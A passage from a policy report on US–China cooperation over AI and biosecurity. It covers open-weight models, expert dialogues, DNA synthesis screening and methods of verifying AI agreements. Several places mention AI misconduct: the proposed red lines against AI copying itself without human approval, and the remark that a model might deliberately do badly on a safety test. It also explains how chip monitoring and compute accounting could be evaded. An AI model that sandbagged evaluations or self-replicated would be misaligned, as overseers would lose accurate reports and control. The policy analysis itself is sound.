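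Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also favors modest goals, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Some Chinese experts want to go further. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes better communication about major incidents and joint discussions on safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao is more cautious about military subjects and would build on existing principles there before attempting technical cooperation.

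RAND's nontechnical list is a good starting point, but it would not be enough for long. Two governments could agree that a model must not help terrorists and still disagree about whether a particular model does. To settle that disagreement, they would have to compare at least some tests.

### Do open-weight models make sharing easier?

The developer of an open-weight model has already shared it with everyone. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) observes that both governments now support such models, but that the leading American companies mostly release their weaker ones. DeepSeek releases its best models, and larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu have moved in the same direction.

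Werbach has no doubt that the Chinese state encourages this. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology, and they want the United States to support more open models of its own in response. There are probably commercial reasons too. A foreign company that wouldn't send its data to China can run a Chinese model on its own computers, and the Chinese developer doesn't have to provide the chips.

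Open weights make some kinds of sharing much easier. American officials can test a Chinese open-weight model without permission, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The two countries could also run the same test on a model they both have and compare scores, which would show whether their testing methods agree without exposing any secret model. Even with open weights, a developer can still keep its training data and methods secret.

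The common danger is greater because nobody can recall or fix a model once people have copied it, even if its developer later discovers a dangerous ability. Users can also often remove its safeguards with further training. Werbach suggests research on "kill switches" and on digital fingerprints that would show which model an attacker had used, but a kill switch would be hard to enforce on a computer the attacker controls. The Chinese company Zhipu has argued that wide access is itself a defense against harm. This argument is more convincing for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, than for biology, where developing a vaccine takes much longer than downloading a model.

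Open-weight models give the United States a selfish reason to help Chinese developers with safety, much as it once wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to have good locks against unauthorized use. American companies will often be the first to see a dangerous ability in their models, because they are ahead. If they told Chinese developers what to test for, the Chinese could check for it before releasing a model that anyone can download. The warning would reveal something about American progress, but without it, terrorists could get the same ability from a Chinese model a few months later.

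Such an exchange would work only if Chinese companies were willing to delay or withhold a model that failed the test. They might suspect that the warning was an attempt to slow a competitor. A test they could run themselves would be more persuasive than an American assurance, but it would also reveal more.

### What have the expert dialogues achieved?

Experts outside government have discussed these subjects for years in Track 2 talks, which involve no serving officials. Brookings and Tsinghua began a dialogue on AI and security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Members of both delegations wrote the glossary and *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson).

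The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together prominent computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, for five meetings on extreme AI risks since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to develop weapons. In Venice later that year, they called AI safety a "global public good", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

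These statements show that leading scientists from both countries can agree on which AI risks to fear. The dialogues may not have changed anyone's mind, though, because scientists who were already worried had more reason to attend. No government adopted the red lines as law.

The best evidence of influence comes from China. In a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how ideas about AI safety spread through international forums and were adapted in China. Yao signed the statements from the first three dialogues, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists him among the association's leaders. The dialogues therefore probably contributed to the association's creation, but China also had other reasons to create it, including wanting a counterpart to the safety institutes that the United States and Britain had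 set up.

The evidence is weaker for the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* reports that some defense officials in each capital were once nearly convinced that the other country was putting AI in or near its nuclear command. Experts from both countries had been discussing military AI for five years before Biden and Xi made their statement. Those discussions may have reduced suspicion, but the statement was easy for both presidents to make anyway.

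It is also hard to tell why the 2026 talks happened when they did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes how three American experts traveled to discuss loss of control over AI before the Beijing summit. The experts may have helped prepare for the official dialogue, but the trade negotiations would be enough to explain its timing.

### Did joint research grow while official ties shrank?

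In the China Focus essay, a runner-up for a 2026 prize, Yaqi Li claims that joint research on AI governance "intensified" while official cooperation collapsed. He means research on risks, definitions and possible rules, not agreements between governments. He suggests that it survived because private foundations paid for much of it and it didn't need a president's approval.

Li shows that contacts continued after the official AI talks stopped. Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, and the Safe AI Forum held a workshop with scholars at Fudan University in March 2026. Researchers from 11 countries signed a list of safety research priorities in Singapore in 2025, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in 2026.

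Li would need counts of meetings, papers or funding from before and after the official talks stopped to show that research grew, and he gives none. His figures for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may even suggest a decline. He reports twelve rounds and cites sources from 2024. If the total was already twelve in 2024, the dialogue had met more than twice a year until then and has met only about once a year since.

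Other data doesn't settle the question. Bucknall and colleagues found that China became the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017, but their figures stop before 2023, and most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, estimates that China's monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Jewish World Review. That shows growing interest within China, but many of those papers may have had no American author. The number of joint US–China papers on neural networks more broadly had been falling for years.

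Li concedes that the research rarely reaches policymakers. In Washington, the experts who meet Chinese colleagues and the analysts who advise Congress on competition with China mostly belong to separate circles. Chinese researchers tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreign partners wonder whether they are speaking for themselves. Li suggests that governments hire people who have taken part in the dialogues and give standards agencies a formal way to use what the dialogues produce. The glossary would be an easy way to test this, since officials setting up the incident channel will need agreed terms for what they report.

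## Where do the two countries share an interest in preventing biological misuse?

Some of the clearest agreement between American and Chinese experts is on biology. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published the results of their Track 2 talks in the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. The first of its seven priorities is preventing non-state actors from misusing biology. NTI and CACDA also call for mandatory synthesis screening, safeguards on AI models used in biology, and common standards for overseeing dual-use research.

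### Why terrorism is the easiest subject

A government might hope to gain from a new drug or even a new weapon, but not from a terrorist group releasing a contagious disease. The outbreak could reach both countries wherever it began, and the attackers may have no territory to retaliate against. In terms of the earlier game, the shared loss is large and there is almost no prize for acting alone. The Diplomat (2024) argued for this reason that talks on AI should begin with keeping chemical and biological weapons from spreading. Teng, a Chinese expert quoted in China Daily in June 2026, called cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession, but would limit it to shared risks such as attacks by non-state actors.

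Many precautions are worth taking even if the other country does nothing. The newsletter ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation from "demonstrated" cooperation. In contingent cooperation, such as arms control, a country that keeps its word loses out if its rival cheats. In demonstrated cooperation, each government does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has done it. Pandemic prevention fits the demonstrated kind. According to ChinaTalk, COVID-19 cost the US economy about $26 billion a day at its peak, so even a small reduction in the chance of another pandemic would justify considerable spending.

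The two organizations also agreed that nobody should ever create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural cells. Immune systems might not recognize them. Nobody has made one, so neither country would have to give up an existing program.

A careless laboratory could do as much damage as a terrorist, but laboratory accidents are harder for governments to discuss. Governments license laboratories and often pay for them, so an accident embarrasses the state. NTI named both misuse and catastrophic accidents as shared concerns during an earlier round of the dialogue, but the 2026 statement does not mention accidents. A terrorist can also work inside a state laboratory. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

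### Why has so little come of it?

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has done the most visible harm to cooperation. In 2021 a joint team of Chinese scientists and experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) said the virus was extremely unlikely to have come from a laboratory accident in Wuhan. The WHO's director-general wanted further study, but China rejected a second phase that would have included audits of Wuhan's laboratories. In 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and the White House declared on its website that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. China replied with a paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared first in the United States. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said it could not settle the question without data China had not provided.

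A Chinese official who reports a laboratory accident today can expect Americans to treat it as evidence about the origin of Covid-19. American policy has also become stricter. A May 2025 executive order stopped federal funding in China for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful, and a broader policy on high-risk research followed in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, called foreign research without proper oversight too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). These restrictions keep American money out of unsafe laboratories, but they also end projects that let American scientists see how those laboratories work.

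Each government also suspects the other of preparing biological weapons. In *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say* (Heath, 2024), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security links all the most severe risks from man-made biological agents to China. The Chinese government has repeatedly demanded more openness about American military laboratories.

Glenn Cross and Seth Carus think fears of an approaching biological arms race are overstated, according to a reading list from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CGSR (2026). They argue that states have struggled to find military uses for biological weapons and would face political consequences for having them. They still acknowledge American concerns about whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors to check. Their argument is a good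 reason not to assume the worst, but it will not reassure officials who must prepare for a state that pursues these weapons anyway.

Another obstacle is that governments fear revealing their defenses, which would limit what they put into the shared knowledge bank proposed in the 2023 game. This fear matters less for checks on DNA orders, because companies carry them out and the checks need not reveal anything about vaccines or military medicine.

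### How AI changes the danger

Recent assessments generally conclude that AI is making biological expertise easier to obtain, but they disagree about how much this has raised the danger so far. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing some of their best models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Participants in a 2026 workshop at the same Livermore center thought the dangers from states, accidents and malicious groups all remained, but that experts were less certain about them than they had been two years earlier (CGSR's workshop report, 2026). In June scientists, technologists and former officials published GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls the evidence on present threats mixed but the trend clear.

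The first public reports of actual misuse came in September 2026. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, an essay by Nathan Paxton, describes Anthropic's report of incidents that could have supported weapons development and Google's report of one user who tried to create a guide. The reports are evidence of attempts but not of a working weapon. They also show how hard it is to judge intent, since legitimate scientists ask many of the same questions. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply.

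AI makes each country's safety depend more on the other's companies, because people in either country can misuse models made in the other. Americans, for example, can download Chinese open-weight models. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have much less effective safeguards. Both countries therefore have a direct interest in better Chinese safeguards, since people in China would be just as vulnerable to misuse as Americans.

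However, AI may make the governments trust each other less. Paxton argues that suspicion in one part of a rivalry spreads to others. If Washington seeks a decisive lead in AI and shuts China out, Beijing may begin to fear American biological weapons too. Each side's defensive research will then look more threatening to the other. In the stag hunt described earlier, this would increase the shared loss from racing and make each side less confident in its rival. Measures that need little trust therefore have the best chance of success.

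### What does a DNA supplier check?

Synthesis screening is one way to help prevent biological misuse. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from companies. A company that screens compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is before deciding whether to fill, delay or refuse it. AI may help someone design a harmful sequence, but someone still has to make the DNA.

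Screeners cannot rely on lists of known dangers alone. *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025), a paper by Chinese researchers, warns that scientists can increasingly make genes and microbes that are hard to classify, and that AI is speeding this up. Screeners also need to judge what an unfamiliar sequence might do, and to know their customers well enough to notice when an order makes no sense for them.

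A gap in one country's DNA screening weakens the other's because DNA is easy to ship. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screen, 90% of those catch a dangerous order, and a buyer chooses a supplier at random, the chance of stopping the order is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the buyer knows which suppliers don't screen, the chance could fall to zero, which is why Sentinel Bio also wants to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers are lax.

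Estimates of current screening coverage depend on whether one counts capacity or companies. According to ChinaTalk, companies with about 80% of the world's nucleic acid synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen. These findings can both be right if a few large companies hold most of the capacity. The remaining danger would then lie mostly with small suppliers, which have the least money for screening and the least reputation to lose.

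### The American rules

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 DNA screening framework with a stricter policy, 15 months after the deadline President Trump had set. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

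An approved supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to a screener whose methods the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The earlier system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's laboratory. Except for limited offline use, new machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

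The policy's largest gap is that private laboratories don't have to follow it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), 王 reports that several American scientists see other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only inside the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to carry out its role.

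Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would require screening. They have unusual support because large suppliers already pay for screening and compete with companies that don't. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed the June open letter supporting a mandate. Their companies would bear little of the cost, because DNA suppliers would have to do the screening.

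### What do Chinese suppliers do?

China has no national requirement to screen synthetic DNA orders, but several of its largest suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen them. BGI joined in 2017, and GenScript and Tsingke are also members. The consortium can't audit or punish companies outside it. China's Biosecurity Law requires government departments to monitor the trade in organisms, toxins and equipment that terrorists could use. Regulators could interpret this requirement as a basis for screening, although the law doesn't mention screening.

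ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, but the country accounted for 0.9 billion yuan of a 7.16 billion yuan global market in 2023, or about 13%, according to a presentation by Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University (*Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, 2025). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that China has many small suppliers, which the promises of BGI and GenScript would not cover.

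Chinese regulators have some advantages if they decide to require screening of DNA orders. ChinaTalk argues that confirming a customer's identity takes more work than checking a sequence, and that the Chinese state already verifies most people's identities. Screening would also help compensate for China's many open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. The main economic objection is that screening could slow Chinese biotechnology, but ordering DNA takes only days of the years needed to develop a drug.

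The United States could also use its buying power to promote screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that rules for selling to them could reduce the risk from about half of all orders. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes a similar case. Such rules need no treaty, because a Chinese company would comply to keep its American customers.

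That estimate assumes a rule covering the whole American market, and Congress has not passed one. American trade policy could weaken the incentive further. If the BIOSECURE Act keeps a Chinese supplier out of federally funded work, the supplier has little reason to meet a standard that applies only to that work. An American rule would also have limited effect on small Chinese companies that sell mostly at home.

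### Warnings about suspicious customers

Screening works better if suppliers can warn each other. When a company refuses a suspicious customer, that customer can still try a company abroad that doesn't know about the refusal. No single supplier sees everything a customer has bought, so some purchasing patterns show up only when companies or governments compare records.

Mehta and Hopkins write that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent this exchange. They mention an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals. The laboratory's discovery led to calls for tighter measures, especially towards Chinese suppliers. Warnings are also sensitive because they name a person who may be innocent, and the order itself may reveal a company's unpublished research. The receiving government might suspect the sender of trying to learn about its laboratories, and the sender might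 not want to admit that it has a potential terrorist.

Chinese data law is another obstacle. Under the new American policy, screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, but China's Data Security Law forbids giving foreign law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval. A Chinese company that wanted to become an approved supplier to American laboratories might therefore need Beijing's permission to report flagged orders.

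ChinaTalk suggests starting with a shared minimum standard and annual totals, such as how many orders each country's suppliers screened and how many they referred for human review. Each government would deal with its own suspicious customers privately. A neutral body could help later, such as the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Swiss nonprofit that already provides free screening software. Totals would not catch a customer who moves from one country to the other, but they would give officials a reason to meet before they have an urgent warning to pass on.

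### The Tianjin guidelines

The two countries have already written one set of biological rules together, though the rules are voluntary. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines began as a model code of conduct for scientists that China and Pakistan proposed to members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016. In 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership (a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering) rewrote the code. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) report in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* that more than 20 scientists from 16 countries discussed the draft, and that the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry supported the work.

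The InterAcademy Partnership's *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* sets out ten principles that apply to the whole course of research. Under these principles, scientists should follow the law, consider how others could misuse their work, and weigh the risks before publishing it. Institutions should train their staff and set up ways to oversee risky projects. The principles also cover talking to the public and working with other countries. They are intended for governments as well as scientists to build into their own rules.

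The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines on July 7, 2021, and China and Pakistan submitted them to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention that August. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* urged the treaty's members to adopt them too. The members did not do so at their 2022 review conference, where they could not agree on a full review of the treaty.

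Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that China introduced the guidelines amid sustained tension with the United States over the origins of COVID-19, so it is encouraging that they exist at all. Scientists wrote the text and the two foreign ministries stayed in the background, which probably made agreement easier. The guidelines also leave out the hardest questions, since they contain no accusations and require no inspections. An academy's endorsement doesn't show that any laboratory has changed its practices.

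### Did biology get a place in the 2026 AI talks?

Many people asked the two countries to cooperate on preventing biological misuse. Before the Beijing summit in May, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* urged the two governments to seek common ground on keeping AI from helping people acquire biological or chemical weapons. ChinaTalk called for synthesis screening to be on the agenda for September, and NTI published Paxton's essay on the day Trump and Xi met at the White House.

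The public accounts do not mention biology by name. Before the September talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "shared risks" and expected to discuss both open and closed models, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. According to ChinaTechNews.com, his November speech covered model testing, human judgment and the incident channel. Officials may have discussed biology privately as part of one of these topics. But Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, lead the American side, and neither is responsible for biological security.

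The incident channel could still be useful. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag AI incidents that threaten national security, which is broad enough to include a user asking an AI system for help with a weapon. The two governments would have to decide whether to report such attempts, and whether a suspicious DNA order counts as an AI incident if nobody knows whether the customer used AI to design it.

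Biology is also an awkward subject for exchanges on AI testing. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that the two countries should compare how they test models for extreme risks without sharing specialized biological knowledge that could increase those risks. Officials could describe how they organize a test, who takes part and what they do when a model fails, while keeping the questions and answers secret.

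### Common safeguards on biological AI models

Two kinds of AI model raise concern about biological misuse. General chatbots can explain biology to people with little training, and their developers can train them to refuse dangerous requests. Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein data and mostly help specialists. University laboratories build many of these tools and publish them for anyone to use. Developers can exclude data about dangerous viruses from training or give only vetted users access to the strongest tools. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access, and a user with the right data can train the model further to partly undo the exclusion.

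In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith proposes common norms for open models and shared standards for assessing risky laboratory work. He also wants the United States to watch online forums for signs that people are developing harmful models, and does not rule out exchanging such intelligence with China. That exchange faces the same mistrust as warnings about DNA customers, though a warning about a public model reveals less because anyone can already inspect the model.

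A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center relies more on enforcement. The US government would decide what safety results frontier models must achieve, and licensed private auditors would check that developers achieve them. Treaties and shared technical standards would later extend the system abroad. Starting at home makes sense, since American negotiators can hardly ask China for audits that American companies don't face. But auditors would have to see how a company tests its models for dangerous biology, and Chinese companies would not let American auditors see this, so each country would need its own auditors and some reason to trust the other country's.

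Only careful people follow voluntary codes. In 2024 many leading protein designers promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but someone planning an attack would not sign. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that even a regulation is effectively voluntary without audits or consequences.

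The objection is weaker where those who follow a code control what others can obtain. A DNA supplier that follows a voluntary code also checks customers who have never heard of it, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a dangerous request from any user. Nobody controls access to an open design tool after its release, so a code has to influence the developer beforehand. Funders and scientific journals could require developers to assess the risks before publishing a tool, which would cover many university laboratories in both countries without a treaty. The requirement would not cover a private group that trains its own model, but that group would still need to obtain DNA.

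## Could either country check that the other was keeping an agreement?

A government that can check on its rival has less need to trust it. In a stag hunt, inspections can give each country the confidence it needs to hold back. They can also make cheating less attractive, because a country that expects to be caught early has less to gain. How much inspectors can find out depends on the technology.

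### Why AI leaves more traces than gene editing

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The chips are also hard to make in secret. Many steps in their supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

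A gene-editing laboratory can be small, and its equipment is sold worldwide. Badea and Feeney (2024), in *Genome Editing Dilemma*, note that weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to obtain, while living organisms can be found in nature and scientists publish much of the know-how. Peaceful and harmful work can also look the same. A team developing a vaccine may grow the same pathogen as a team making a weapon, so an inspector could see everything in the laboratory without learning its purpose.

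AI's advantage in verification could shrink. Belfield's argument relies on AI progress continuing to require ever larger concentrations of chips, so better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. Inspectors who track chips could also miss the theft of a model, since a thief can copy a finished model onto ordinary storage drives.

### How could inspectors check on AI?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. The table shows the paper's main methods and its 2024 estimates of how long each would take to develop.

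| Method | What it observes | What it could miss | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Declared chips and where they are | Chips that nobody declared | Under 1 year |
| Location signals | How quickly a chip answers distant servers | A false location sent with a stolen digital key | 2–4 years |
| Limits on links between chips | How much data groups of chips can exchange | Training that needs little communication | Under 1 year |
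| Power and network readings | Whether activity resembles approved work | Training disguised as ordinary use | Under 2 years |
| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether the job happened as described | Work that nobody declared | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Hidden flaws in the processor | 2–5 years |
| Tests on secure hardware | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Abilities that the test fails to reveal | 1–4 years |
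| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about secret work | Projects whose staff stay silent | Under 1 year |

Counting chips is the simplest method. Each country would declare its data centers, inspectors would check a sample of the chips, and cameras would show whether any were removed. But millions of AI chips already exist, and nobody has tracked them centrally. Satellite images can reveal new data centers but probably not which ones are for AI. China might also have to declare chips that its companies obtained despite US export controls, which it would be unlikely to do without a promise that nobody would be punished.

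Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. This is difficult because training a model and answering users' questions involve the same basic arithmetic. One solution is "compute accounting", in which a data center explains enough of its chip time to show that the remainder is too little for a forbidden training run.

A center with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 90% of those, 720,000 remain. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs five million chip-hours, but seven such centers working together would have just enough. Even small centers might therefore need monitoring. Declared work can also hide a violation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that officially needed 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25, and a cheat could pass off forbidden work as this repetition.

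Inspectors could confirm a declared computing job by rerunning part of it in a data center that both countries trusted, but no such data center exists. The inspectors would also need the model's code and weights, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

Limiting the links between chips is less intrusive. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. This would hinder large-scale training, which requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, but a chatbot could still run on one group because it sends out only text. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon. However, it could block permitted work with images and video, and new training methods might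 get around it.

Power readings are easier to evade. A government could disguise training as ordinary use by slowing it by perhaps 20%, a small sacrifice for a decisive advantage. The readings would be more reliable if inspectors could first watch approved work while reading the code, then look for departures from its usual power pattern.

A secure processor could sit beside each chip and monitor or restrict its work, in a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Each country would have to be sure that the other had not built in a back door. Secure hardware could also show that the model in use was the one tested, but not that the test had found all of its dangerous abilities. A developer might deliberately make the model do badly on the test, or the model might do so itself.

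Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for immature technology. But they assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the September 11 attacks, and governments have shown nothing close to that in the 2026 talks. Most of the methods also concern large training runs, but further training of an existing model can produce dangerous abilities too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that better research on verification may even help cheaters.

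### A proposed agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a US–China agreement is much more ambitious than anything the two governments have discussed. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the agreement, the two countries would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming more capable until researchers knew how to make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models.

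The rules depend on how many calculations it takes to train a model:

- Above 10^24, training would be banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, it would be free of controls.

The coalition would ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make verification harder. It would pressure countries that stayed out, with sanctions if necessary, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort.

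The plan would build up to these rules in stages. Inspectors would first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant devices could later replace some inspections. This order makes sense because the devices don't exist yet, but it puts the most intrusive checks at the start, when the two governments would trust each other least.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the objections to the agreement. The world would lose the benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, the agreement could create new openings for authoritarian power, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The political will does not yet exist. They still think racing is worse, though someone who thinks extinction is much less likely than they do could reasonably disagree.

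The upper limit on computing power and the research ban would be particularly hard to enforce. The limit is lower than the computing power used to train DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, so the agreement would forbid companies to repeat what they had already done. Enforcing the research ban would depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers, because researchers can develop new ideas without a data center. It could also require governments to watch scientists closely, which many Americans would oppose.

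Belfield explores a less restrictive approach. An international agency would inspect countries that continued to train advanced models, and only countries that met its standards could import the best chips. This would give governments a reason to accept inspections, but importing the chips would matter less to China if it could make equally good ones itself.

### Why a limit on AI might not last

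An agreement that works at first could become harder to keep even if nobody cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research but mostly by learning from the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn as the gap closed.

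In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats late in the pause has the same AI it had when the pause began but many more chips, so it catches up faster than if it had cheated early. That gives the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond.

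Let w be the number of months the leader has to respond, and m the rate at which monitoring discovers a secret program, in discoveries per month. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a successful cheat gets 3.2. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it starts racing again and the cheat gets only 1. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

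2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires at least a 32% chance of discovery, or mw ≥ 0.383, where m is the level of monitoring and w is the number of months the leader has to respond. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race, so m can be at most 0.056 and w must be at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
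|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The time needed to catch up falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A verified promise by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader would extend the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and worth more to both countries.

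More evenly matched countries would have less time. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost. Export controls may therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, even though they make China more suspicious of one.

The dates are only illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and costs without evidence about what governments value. With the much higher risk of catastrophe from the scenario the model is based on, an agreement can work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The model also treats overtaking the leader during the pause as a decisive gain, although in the main simulation a leader that restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

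A 32% chance of discovery might not reassure a government either. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Monitoring that caught most cheating would cost more and shorten the agreement.

The general point is more convincing than the dates. If computing power keeps growing, a fixed gap between two countries' models gives a false sense of security. Negotiators could respond by requiring faster detection each year or setting an early end date for the pause. They could also limit new chips, since the time needed to catch up falls only because computing power grows.

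Nuclear treaties can expire too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The two countries renewed it for five years, but Russia later suspended its participation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

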